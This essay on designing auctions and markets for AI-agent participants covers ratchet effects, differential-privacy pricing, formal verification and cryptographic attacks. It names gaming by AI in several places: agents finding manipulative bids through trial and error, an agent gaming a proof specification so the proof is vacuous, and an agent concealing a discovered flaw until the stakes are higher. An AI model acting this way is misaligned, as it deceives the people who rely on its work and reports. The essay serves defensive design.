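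A general ban also makes the law harder to predict. A plant owner with an unusual but honest reason for a low bid can't be sure that a regulator will believe it. FERC's rule requires proof of intent, and there was plenty in JPMorgan's case, including a staff spreadsheet projecting profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018. But if a company tells an AI agent to maximise profit and the agent finds the same bids by trial and error, it may be that nobody at the company intended to mislead the operator or even knows how the agent makes its money.

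Regulators' powers can change too. A&O Shearman's *Energy Company Settles Long-Running Dispute With FERC After Jarkesy Decision* reports that a Supreme Court ruling cast doubt on FERC's ability to enforce its ban through its own judges. One company then settled for $5 million, far less than FERC had sought. The ban is still in use, and FERC's *Orders to Show Cause Proceedings* lists an April 2026 penalty against a company that was paid for saving energy but caused no savings.

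Sometimes a designer can close a whole class of gaps without either listing forbidden bids or relying on judgement. Let r be a plant's market revenue and c its actual cost. If compensation covers only losses, the plant's profit is

$$r-c+\max(0,\,c-r)=\max(r-c,\,0).$$

No bid that loses money at market prices can then earn a profit, however clever. This applies worst-case design to the payment instead of the bids. The operator must measure the plant's costs accurately, and the owner gains a reason to exaggerate them, but auditing fuel bills is easier than anticipating every possible bid.

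### Letting the designer search first

Designers can use AI to look for gaps before a market opens. They have two advantages over an attacker: they can search before any money is at risk, and they know what they want the rules to achieve. Suppose a draft has n flaws and each search finds any given flaw with probability p. After k independent searches, the chance that at least one flaw remains is

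$$1-\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)^n.$$

With ten flaws and a one-half chance of finding each, it is about 27% after five searches and 1% after ten.

Real searches are less reliable, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. If the attacker's model can recognise a kind of flaw that the designer's can't, more searches with the designer's model won't find it. The attacker also needs only one flaw, while the designer has to repair them all without creating new ones. On EVMbench, agents did better at finding and exploiting a flaw than at listing every flaw or fixing the code without breaking it.

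How much can be repaired after an exploit depends on the type of market. The California operator could change its rules within weeks and recover some of the money later. Some smart contracts cannot be changed once they are running, and a thief can empty one in seconds, so nearly all the repair has to happen before launch. For rules in ordinary language, the designer also has to tell its AI what counts as a flaw. For example, a search for any bid that loses money at market prices but earns a profit after compensation would probably have found JPMorgan's first strategy.

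Researchers could test whether attack or repair gains more by writing new market rules and giving them to two teams of AI agents. The rules would need to be new because current models know the Australian and Californian cases from their training. One team would search the draft for gaps and repair them. The other would then trade under the repaired rules for profit, after which the first team could make further repairs. Repair is winning if the attackers' profits fall towards zero over successive rounds, and attack is winning if each repair opens about as many gaps as it closes.

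The researchers should repeat the contest with attackers that are weaker than, as strong as, and stronger than the repairers, because a designer can't assume it will have the best model. In some rounds, a human judge should be able to cancel trades after hearing from both sides. If the judge cancels many honest trades, or lets dishonest ones stand because the excuses for them are better argued, the designer would do better to spend the money on another search.

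## Whether a one-round guarantee survives repeated play

Suppose a seller offers a similar painting every day in a second-price auction. Ada, who values each one at 10, is the only bidder, so she pays the reserve price whenever her bid is at least that high. Today's reserve is 4, and tomorrow's will be 80% of whatever she bids today. If she bids 10 both days, she gains 6 today and only 2 tomorrow, when the reserve is 8. If she bids 5 today, she still pays 4 and tomorrow's reserve is also 4, so she gains 6 each day, for a total of 12 instead of 8.

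Honesty is still a dominant strategy in each auction taken separately, because once the seller has set the reserve, no bid does better for Ada than her true value of 10. But any bid of 4 or more wins today's painting for 4, so she can lie today without losing anything and choose the lie that helps her most tomorrow. The table shows what happens if she follows the same plan every day.

| Ada's daily bid | Her gain over 2 days | Her gain over 100 days | Seller's revenue over 100 days |
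|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 8 | 204 | 796 |
| 5 | 12 | 600 | 400 |
| exactly the reserve | 12.8 | 980 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 0 |

If Ada bids 0 on the first day, she loses that day's painting, but the reserve is zero from the second day on. This is worth doing over 100 days but not over two, so how a bidder lies depends on how patient she is. The seller would have earned 400 over the 100 days by keeping the reserve at 4 and ignoring her bids.

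Economists call this the ratchet effect. The name comes from studies of Soviet planning, where managers held back output because a factory that beat its target got a higher target the next year.

More sensible ways of learning from bids have the same weakness. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) considers a seller who starts with a price of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then always charges the price that would have earned the most from earlier bids. A different bidder may come each day, but bidders return from time to time. Someone who values the item at 0.4 can't profitably buy it at 0.5, so they lose nothing by bidding 0 to lower later prices. Someone who values it at 0.9 bids exactly 0.5. With bids like these, the price may end up close to zero.

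### Who learns from a bid

Bidders had reasons to hide their values long before AI agents could bid on their behalf. In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990) attributed the rarity of sealed second-price auctions to fear of cheating and, especially, to bidders' reluctance to reveal what they would pay. The construction firm whose honest bid exposed its profit to banks and unions had reason to be reluctant even though it bid only once.

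Varian argued in 1995 that a software agent with a dominant strategy has no need for secrecy, but his argument covers only a single sale. He also asked what technological and social safeguards could stop sellers from using records of past behaviour to estimate what a buyer will pay, and left the question open.

Some companies have experimented with charging customers different prices based on their past purchases (Pai and Roth, *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, 2013). Texas and other US states alleged in an antitrust lawsuit that Google used advertisers' past bids to set a separate minimum price for each of them on its advertising exchange, which ran second-price auctions at the time. If the allegation is right, an advertiser who bid honestly was in Ada's position, perhaps without knowing it.

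Rivals can exploit past bids too, even if the seller never changes the reserve. Suppose Ada has 15 to spend on two paintings sold on consecutive days, each worth 10 to her and 9 to Bo. If both bid their true values on the first day, Ada wins, pays 9 and has 6 left. Bo then wins the second painting for 6 and gains 3. But if Bo knows from earlier sales that Ada will bid 10, he can bid 9.90 on the first day. That leaves her with only 5.10, so he wins the second painting for 5.10 and gains 3.90. This would be risky if he had to guess her value, because he would win the first painting and overpay if her bid were between 9 and 9.90.

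The information participants see also affects how they compete in repeated markets. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices for identical goods. Models that saw the full price history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices above the competitive level, while models that received summaries of their own profits moved towards competitive pricing. The second group also chose probabilities for a range of prices instead of posting one price each period, so information may not explain the whole difference.

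### Limiting what one bid can change

The simplest remedy is to fix the reserve in advance and never learn from bids. The seller then loses revenue whenever bidders value the goods more than expected. Differential privacy is a compromise in which the seller learns from the bidders as a group but hardly at all from any one of them.

Computer scientists developed differential privacy in the 2000s to let organisations publish statistics without exposing individuals. Let D and D′ be two sets of bids that differ in one person's bid, and let M be a procedure that uses the bids and some randomness to choose an outcome, such as a price. M is ε-differentially private if

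$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every such pair and every set of outcomes S. If ε is 0.1, for example, one person who changes their bid can raise a 50% chance of a low price to at most 55.3%.

In 2007 McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, showed that this property also limits how much anyone can gain by lying. Suppose a participant's payoff u is always between 0 and 1. A lie multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the average payoff by at most the same factor:

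$$E[u\mid\text{lie}]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,E[u\mid\text{truth}].$$

Subtracting the honest payoff from both sides gives

$$E[u\mid\text{lie}]-E[u\mid\text{truth}]\;\le\;(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,E[u\mid\text{truth}]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}-1,$$

because the honest payoff is at most 1. With ε at 0.01, no lie can gain more than about 1% of the payoff range. The bound holds whatever the participant wants and however well it predicts the others.

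A common way to choose a price privately is the exponential mechanism. If R(p) is the revenue that price p would earn from the reported values, and the highest possible price is 1, the seller picks each price with probability proportional to

$$e^{\varepsilon R(p)/2}.$$

Prices that would earn more are therefore more likely to be chosen. One buyer can change R(p) by at most 1, so a single report has little effect on the odds.

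### Many rounds and many inputs

The guarantee weakens each time the seller uses the same bid again. If Ada's bid today affects the prices in the next 100 auctions, and each price is private with ε = 0.01, the values of ε add up to 1. With her total payoff from those auctions scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound on her gain from lying is

$$e^{100\times 0.01}-1\approx 1.72,$$

which is more than the whole payoff range and so rules nothing out. A sharper calculation, which allows an extra error of one in a million, brings the total ε down to about 0.54. The bound is then still 71%.

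The bound also weakens when one participant controls several inputs. With k inputs it becomes e^(kε) − 1, so it is again 1.72 for a bidder with 100 false names. It still usefully limits what small groups can gain, whereas Pai and Roth point out that strategy-proof mechanisms generally offer no protection against collusion. Avigad (2008), in lecture slides on McSherry and Talwar's paper, adds that payments between group members make no difference, because the bound applies to the group's total payoff. The effects of false names and repeated rounds multiply, so ten names whose bids each affect ten rounds use up as much privacy as 100 names in one round.

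A seller can slow this loss by adding noise to subtotals for blocks of days and reusing those subtotals. Suppose it sets each day's price using the number of earlier bids that reached 8. If it adds fresh noise to the full total every day, Ada's first bid enters up to 100 noisy totals. Instead, it can get the total for the first 14 days by adding the noisy subtotals for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Over 100 days, no bid enters more than seven subtotals. With ε = 0.01 for each subtotal, the overall ε is 0.07 and the bound is 7.3%.

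The noise in each subtotal is then typically about as large as 100 bids. A seller who gets one bid a day would learn almost nothing from these subtotals, but one who gets thousands a day could still set a sensible price.

### When every report is nearly best

Differential privacy makes honesty nearly the best strategy by ensuring that a participant's report barely affects the outcome. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) points out that any other report is then nearly the best too, and shows that the slight remaining incentive can lead everyone to misreport.

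Suppose 1,000 buyers each value a piece of software at 1.10, and the seller uses the exponential mechanism to choose between prices of 0.50 and 1. If all the buyers are honest, the seller almost certainly charges 1 and earns 1,000. But a buyer who claims a value of 0.60 makes the lower price slightly more likely and can still buy at either price, so claiming the lower value is a dominant strategy. If everyone does it, the price is almost certainly 0.50 and revenue falls by half, even though the buyers never agreed to coordinate.

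If payoffs range from $0 to $1, an ε of 0.01 limits the gain from a lie to about one cent per sale. People might not bother to lie for one cent, but a program could gain up to about $10,000 by lying in a million sales. A designer therefore can't assume that an AI agent told to maximise profit will pass up such small gains.

Noise also reduces revenue. With ε at 0.01 and 100 possible prices, the standard guarantee for the exponential mechanism limits the revenue shortfall to about 1,520 times the highest price, with 95% confidence. This limit guarantees nothing with 1,000 buyers, but with a million it may be a small fraction of revenue. Pai and Roth note that the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of buyers, compared with its square root for an earlier mechanism that is exactly strategy-proof. In a large enough market, the seller can therefore earn more by accepting that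 buyers have a small incentive to lie.

Making reports binding gives buyers a reason to be honest. Nissim and colleagues combine the private mechanism with an occasional random price. When the random price comes up, the seller makes each buyer act on the value they reported. In the software example, a buyer who claimed 0.60 can't buy at a price of 1 and misses out on a gain of 0.10.

If the random price is equally likely to be 0.50 or 1, this lie costs 0.05 on average each time the seller uses that price. Nissim and colleagues limit the gain from lying in the private mechanism to 2ε. If ε is 0.001, that limit is 0.002, which is 4% of 0.05, so the seller needs to use the random price in 4% of sales. Honesty is then strictly best, even for a program that pursues the smallest gains. But if the seller used each report in 100 sales and checked it only once, ε for each sale would have to be about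 100 times smaller, which requires a much larger market.

### Learning a reserve price from bidders who plan ahead

Huang and colleagues use a similar combination to learn a reserve price over T days. On most days, their seller charges the price that looks best based on noisy totals of earlier bids, which it keeps in blocks as above. On a small share α of days, it picks a price at random. All prices are multiples of α between 0 and 1.

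Suppose α = 0.1 and a bidder values the item at 0.8 but bids 0.5. On any given day, random prices of 0.6 and 0.7 each have a probability of 0.1/11, or about 0.9%. The bidder misses a gain of 0.2 at the first price and 0.1 at the second, so the lie costs about 0.0027 a day on average. Any bid more than 2α from the true value costs at least α³/2, which is 0.0005 here.

The noise keeps the later benefit of a lie below that cost. If nobody bids on more than τ days, a bidder who lies on one day can gain at most about 2ετ afterwards. Setting ε to α³/(4τ) makes this gain no larger than α³/2, so a rational bidder stays within 2α of the true value. For a bidder who comes on ten days, with α = 0.1, ε is 0.000025. The bids are close enough to honest for the seller to find a good price.

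Over T sales, the seller's revenue falls short of what the best fixed price would earn by at most about αT once T exceeds roughly τ/α⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. With α at 0.1 and τ at 10, that threshold is 100,000 sales. The total shortfall grows like T^(3/4), so the shortfall per sale shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many sales.

This guarantee holds only if no bidder takes part in more than a small share of the sales, or if bidders value later gains at least slightly less than present ones. The less they discount later gains, the more sales the seller needs. Kareem Amin and colleagues proved that no pricing algorithm can guarantee a useful result if the same bidder comes every day and values future gains as much as present ones. Small advertisers on a large exchange may meet the first condition. A company that dominates the bidding doesn't, though it may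 appear to if it bids under many names.

Bidders' impatience is a poor safeguard when the bidders are software. If a bidder discounts the future only because of a 5% annual interest rate, a gain tomorrow is worth 99.987% as much as a gain today. For α = 0.1, the seller then needs about 75 million daily sales, which would take about 200,000 years. Faster auctions don't help, because the bidder discounts less between sales.

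The proof also assumes that bidders see only their own results. If the seller published every bid, rivals could respond directly to Ada's, and noise in the reserve wouldn't limit that response. With several bidders, Huang and colleagues also need many copies of the good each day, so that one person's bid barely changes whether others win or what they pay. Their result therefore doesn't cover selling one painting a day to several bidders.

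### How far a larger market helps

One participant can have a large influence even in a large population. Suppose thousands of people each care most about going where everyone else goes, but some prefer the beach and others prefer the mountains. Everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountains. If a planner chooses between them by counting reported preferences and the count is close, one report can change where everyone goes.

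*Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) solves this problem for a planner who can only recommend actions, as a navigation app recommends routes. It uses joint differential privacy, under which a driver's own route can depend heavily on their destination, but everyone else's routes must be nearly independent of it. Drivers can then gain little by leaving the app or ignoring its advice, provided each driver has only a small effect on every other driver's journey.

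With k possible actions and n players, the most anyone can gain this way is about k^(3/4)/n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For two routes and 10,000 drivers, that is about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, Kearns and colleagues assume that drivers who use the app can't lie about their destinations, so their result protects against a strategist who refuses to take part but not against one who takes part and lies.

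The result for a single decision improves much faster as the market grows than the other two do:

| Result | What shrinks | Rate | Growth needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissim and colleagues, one decision | shortfall from the best outcome | √(ln n / n) | a little over 100 times the participants |
| Kearns and colleagues, recommendations | gain from leaving or disobeying | k^(3/4)/n^(1/4) | 10,000 times the players |
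| Huang and colleagues, repeated sales | revenue shortfall per sale | 1/T^(1/4) | 10,000 times the sales |

The slower rate is acceptable for an advertising exchange that runs billions of auctions, but not for a government that sells spectrum a few times a decade. The government would do better to set its reserve prices without using the same companies' earlier bids.

### Telling a ratchet from a habit

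Recent experiments don't yet show how well language models would exploit a reserve price that depends on their bids. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, a 2026 paper, has agents bid in a series of auctions for the right to work on parts of a task. Under the second-price rule, the researchers make the bidding software bid honestly. The software considers only the current auction, so it has no reason to lie to gain an advantage in later ones.

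Shah and colleagues ran some repeated auctions in which each model saw its own past values and profits as well as everyone's past bids. They told the models to maximise long-run profit, but also told them that values would change from round to round. An old bid is a poor guide to what a bidder will pay next time if values change, so the models had less reason to hide a high value than in Ada's case.

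Low bids in a repeated auction alone wouldn't show that a model was planning ahead. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o planned to bid below its value about equally often whether the winner paid the first-, second- or third-highest bid. Its bids averaged 82% to 88% of its value under all three rules. In a repeated second-price auction, this habit could look like an attempt to keep the reserve price down.

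A better experiment would start with one-off auctions to measure how each agent normally bids. The same agents would then bid in a long series of auctions with unchanging values, knowing whether the reserve was fixed, based on their own past bids, or learned with differential privacy. If an agent bids lower only when its own bids set the reserve, it is responding to the ratchet. If it also bids much lower under the differentially private reserve, the noise isn't protecting the seller as the theory predicts.

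The experimenters should also vary the number of rounds and the share of bids that come from one owner, from 1% to 100%. At some share, the private rule will probably earn less than a fixed reserve. A seller who knew that share could check how concentrated its own market was before deciding whether to learn from the bids.

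## What a proof about a mechanism says about the running system

Suppose the seller of the painting moves the second-price auction online. Ada, Bo and Cy, who value the painting at 10, 9 and 4, send their bids in digital sealed envelopes. A program opens the envelopes, names the winner and charges the second-highest bid. The theorem that honest bidding is a dominant strategy is about a mathematical model of this auction, and it applies to the running program only if several further claims are true.

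| Link | What a proof can establish | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Model | bidding one's value is a dominant strategy | bidders know their values and act only by bidding |
| Written specification | every set of bids leads to exactly one winner and price | the text describes the auction the designer had in mind |
| Code | the program computes what the specification requires | the proof checker, the compiler and any unproved code work |
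| Cryptography | changing a sealed bid is as hard as solving a certain mathematical problem | the problem is hard, and nobody has a secret shortcut |
| Hardware and network | a chip divides correctly, or a protocol copes with lost messages | machines fail only in the ways the model allows |
| Operator | cheating that nobody can detect doesn't pay | the operator runs this program and cares only about revenue |

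An error in the specification can ruin the auction even if a programmer proves that the code matches it. Suppose the specification tells the program to charge "the highest amount below the winning bid". This sounds like the second-price rule but differs when two bids tie. If Bo expects Ada to bid 10, he can bid 10 too. He wins the tie half the time, pays Cy's bid of 4 and gains 5.

### Machine-checked auctions

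*VCG* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2015) defines the VCG mechanism in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Isabelle confirmed that the rules always produce a well-defined allocation and prices, that goods go only to participants, that no good goes to two people, and that no price is negative. The same properties hold for a working program that Isabelle generated from the definitions.

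*An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports two descriptions of the auction and a proof that they are equivalent. One is close to the textbook version, so an economist can check it by reading. The other is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can run.

The list of proved properties doesn't include truthful bidding, and a first-price auction would also have every property on the list. The seller has to get truthfulness from the ordinary theorem about VCG and trust that the Isabelle definition describes the same mechanism. Truthfulness can also be proved with a proof checker. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022) used Coq to prove it for three versions of VCG, and they linked an efficient program for advertising auctions to the general mechanism.

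A proof about the program does not cover the code around it. As Caminati and colleagues explained in *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013), the generated program expects numbered bidders and prices written as fractions. Separate code has to translate what people type into that form, and Isabelle doesn't check it. Suppose Bo types "9,00" and the translation drops the comma. The proved program receives a bid of 900, correctly declares Bo the winner, and charges him Ada's bid of 10 for a painting he values at 9.

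### Bugs in systems with proofs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three research systems that had machine-checked proofs and kept copies of data on several machines.

| Where the bug was | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network, disk and users | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
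| Tools that check the proof and build the program | 3 |
| The proved protocols themselves | 0 |

Several of these bugs would be serious in an auction. In one system, a duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data. If Bo bid 5 and then raised his bid to 9, a second copy of his first message would reset his bid to 5, and Ada would pay 5. Networks duplicate messages by accident, and Ada would have a reason to duplicate this one herself. Another system used line breaks to separate commands and didn't check for line breaks inside a user's text, so a bidder could have hidden a second command inside a bid.

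The worst tool bug was in the program that ran the proof checker. If the underlying prover crashed, this program reported success for anything, even code that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the proved protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. A year of bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs included 12 protocol bugs. The two groups of systems are too different for a strict comparison, but the results are good evidence that proofs work on the parts they cover. The faulty connecting parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, and a testing kit aimed mainly at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A seller with a limited budget should therefore test hardest where proved and unproved code meet.

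### Two correct proofs and an attack

WPA2, a standard for protecting Wi-Fi networks, had proofs for both of its main parts. One part is a handshake in which a laptop and a router agree on a secret key. Researchers proved in 2005 that the key stays secret even if an attacker tampers with messages or repeats them. The other part encrypts the data, and other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as the laptop never uses the same key and packet number twice.

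In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the combination. When the laptop receives the third handshake message, it installs the key and numbers its packets from zero. If an attacker blocks the laptop's acknowledgement, the router sends the third message again. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and restarts the numbering at zero, so two packets get the same key and number.

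Both packets are encrypted with the same stream of digits. Suppose the next digit is 7, and encryption adds it to the message digit and drops any tens. An attacker who knows that one message contained a 3, and sees it sent as 0, can work out the 7. When Bo's bid of 9 is sent as 6, the attacker can then reverse the addition and recover the 9.

Vanhoef notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the attack doesn't contradict the handshake proof, because the key stays secret. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) concludes that experts had closely examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had examined them together. The encryption proof assumed that the laptop installs each key only once, which the handshake proof didn't establish. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first model detailed enough to detect the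 attack and gave the first formal argument that the repaired protocol is secure.

### What "provably secure" means

The auction's sealed envelopes have a proof of their own. In a scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991, a bidder seals a bid b by choosing a random number r and publishing

$$C=g^{b}h^{r},$$

where g and h are public numbers and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock. The bidder later opens the envelope by revealing b and r. If somebody could open it as two different bids, b and b′, then gᵇhʳ would equal gᵇ′hʳ′, and so

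$$h=g^{(b-b')/(r'-r)}.$$

That person would have found the power of g that equals h. Finding that power is the discrete logarithm problem, which no published method solves quickly on ordinary computers when the numbers are large and well chosen. The proof is complete, but it assumes that the problem is hard and that whoever set up the auction didn't make h by raising g to a secret power.

The envelope also hides the bid perfectly, yet the seller can still cheat Ada. If bids are in cents, an accomplice can copy her envelope and divide it by g to make an envelope for a bid one cent lower. After Ada opens hers, the accomplice opens the copy with the same r, and Ada pays 9.99 instead of 9. Nobody read or changed a sealed bid, so both proofs are still correct. The auction also needs non-malleability, which means that nobody can turn one envelope into an envelope for a related bid.

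Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, that the term overstates what the proofs show. They preferred "reductionist arguments", since the proofs only reduce one problem to another. Some reductions are also too loose to mean much in practice. Suppose a proof turns any attack that takes W steps into a solution of the hard problem that takes 2⁴⁰W steps. If the problem needs 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁸. Proofs can also be wrong. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for the encryption method OAEP in 1994, and Victor Shoup found a gap in it only in 2001, after industry had adopted the method.

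Oded Goldreich's reply, *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), defended rigorous definitions and proofs as central to the field. Defenders of this approach say that a conditional theorem is still a theorem, and that mistakes are a reason to check proofs more carefully. Shoup could find the gap in OAEP's security proof because the claim was precise, and other researchers soon repaired the proof for the version in common use.

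Critics can argue that two proofs about WPA2 gave people false confidence, and defenders can answer that the attack broke a condition stated in the encryption proof. The defenders are right that a list of conditions is valuable, but an attacker can read the same list, so it helps the seller only if somebody checks every condition in the finished system.

### When proofs become cheap

Caminati and colleagues found machine-checked proofs laborious to write. AI has since made writing them much easier, but a proof is useful only if people know what it proves. As Caminati and colleagues note, Coq has confirmed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. People can trust that result without reading the proof, because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means.

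An auction has no such agreed statement, so choosing one is the harder part. An AI agent rewarded for delivering a proof that an auction is strategy-proof could define "strategy" so narrowly that only honest bids count. The proof would be valid but useless, because it would not cover dishonest bids. People make similar mistakes by accident. One of the specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was a check that could never fail, because the program had just ensured the condition it tested.

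A designer can test a statement by breaking the mechanism on purpose. The other specification bug was a missing requirement that the system carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that enforced this by changing seven lines, and the damaged program still passed. The seller could likewise change the auction to charge winners their own bids and run the proof again. If the altered auction passes, the statement doesn't cover truthful bidding. An automated version of this test needed about 8,000 attempts on average for one part of the system, though this matters less as proofs become easier to produce.

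Cheap proofs about a design also don't fix code that somebody writes separately. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that such code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions, whether they are people or language models. (Antithesis sells software testing.)

### An assumption that fails later

A proof can stay correct after one of its assumptions fails. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem quickly. An AI system might also find a fast method for solving it on ordinary computers, and its owner could keep the discovery secret.

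In either case, the proof about Pedersen's envelopes would still be correct, because opening an envelope two ways would still solve the problem. But the proof would no longer protect anyone, since an attacker could solve the problem anyway.

Designers can limit the damage from a failed assumption by choosing which property depends on it. Pedersen's envelopes hide bids even from someone with unlimited computing power, so an unopened bid would stay secret. If the assumption failed, bidders might be able to change their bids, but that matters only until the auction ends. Other schemes make bids impossible to change but might let a rival who saved the envelopes read them years later. No scheme can secure both properties against unlimited computing power.

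### Naming the conditions

Calling an auction "collusion-resistant" tells the seller little. Sun and colleagues require such a claim to name a maximum coalition size τ, a limit B on what the coalition can gain, and the strategies it covers. For every coalition C with at most τ members, the claim is

$$E\Big[\sum_{i\in C}u_i\;\Big|\;C\text{ deviates}\Big]-E\Big[\sum_{i\in C}u_i\;\Big|\;C\text{ follows the rules}\Big]\le B.$$

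The table applies this to the painting auction when values can be anything from 0 to 10 and everyone outside the coalition bids honestly.

| Auction | τ | B | Strategies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 1 | 0 | any bid under one name |
| Second-price | 2 | 10 | any bids, with payments between the two members |
| Second-price with a reserve of 8 | 2 | 2 | any bids, with payments between the two members |

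The bound of 10 comes from a case where two bidders each value the painting at 10 and a third values it at 0. If the two compete, the winner pays 10 and gains nothing, but if one stays out, the other gets the painting for free. The reserve price limits that saving to 2. A seller can see from the table that none of these guarantees covers a bribe to the operator.

Sun and colleagues also check whether later steps use what earlier steps established. They tested an escrow contract that holds a buyer's money until an evaluator approves the work. When the evaluator could approve anything, the contract paid for all 12 submissions that broke the agreed requirements. When approval depended on an automatic check, the contract paid for none of them, but it also failed to pay for half of the 16 good submissions until the workers could run the check themselves. Similarly, the auction program could prove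 that the right price is 9, but the proof would be useless if the payment system charged whatever the operator typed in.

For random failures, the seller can add up the risks. If the chance of losing a bid is at most 0.3% and the chance of misreading one is at most 0.2%, the chance that either happens is at most 0.5%, even if the two are related. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that an AI finds a new way to break the cryptography.

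### Testing against trained attackers

A designer can also train AI agents to attack a mechanism before it opens. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) describes training an AI "principal" in a repeated game with three other AI agents, each with seven possible moves. The method searches for the agents' responses that hurt the principal most, while limiting how much the agents may sacrifice to cause that harm. The table shows the principal's average score.

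| Principal trained against | Familiar agents | Mildly hostile agents | Strongly hostile agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar agents | 104 | −6 | −232 |
| Strongly hostile agents | 131 | −23 | −47 |
| The worst responses the search found | 221 | 48 | −53 |

The results varied a lot between training runs, but a principal trained only with familiar agents clearly did badly against strongly hostile ones. Training against the worst responses helped without lowering the score against familiar agents.

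However, the agents still chose from the same seven moves, so the test covered hostility but not actions outside the game. The search can also miss the worst case among the moves it does cover. If T is the set of cases that the search tries and C the full set, then

$$\min_{c\in T}V(M,c)\;\ge\;\min_{c\in C}V(M,c),$$

so testing can make a mechanism look safer than it is. Zhao and colleagues proved that an efficient search comes within a known factor of the worst case in some games, but they used a faster approximation in their experiments.

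How much a failed attack reassures the seller depends on the attacker's ability. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 50% chance that the auction has a serious flaw, and the test agents find nothing. If they would find such a flaw 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 17%. If only a much stronger agent could reliably recognise the flaw, and the test agents would find it 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 49%.

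### What would justify trust

The seller has good grounds to trust the online auction if people with no stake in it can check every step from the guarantee to the payment. They would need an exact statement of the guarantee, a machine-checked proof of it, and a program generated from the same definitions. They would also need to test the unproved code with duplicated, late and malformed bids, and confirm that the payment system charges the price the program calculates. The seller should be able to replace the cryptography without rewriting the auction, and should wait before handing over the painting to leave time to reverse a bad result.

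A record of safe sales is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because an agent that finds a flaw while the seller is auctioning paintings worth 10 may keep quiet until one worth 1,000 comes up. The seller can offer a reward for reporting flaws, but the reward has to match what the agent expects to make by waiting. If that is too expensive, the seller can limit the value of each sale so that the agent gains little by waiting. A government selling spectrum can't divide the sale into small trials, so it has more reason to pay strong attackers to test the auction beforehand and to delay the final transfer of the licences.
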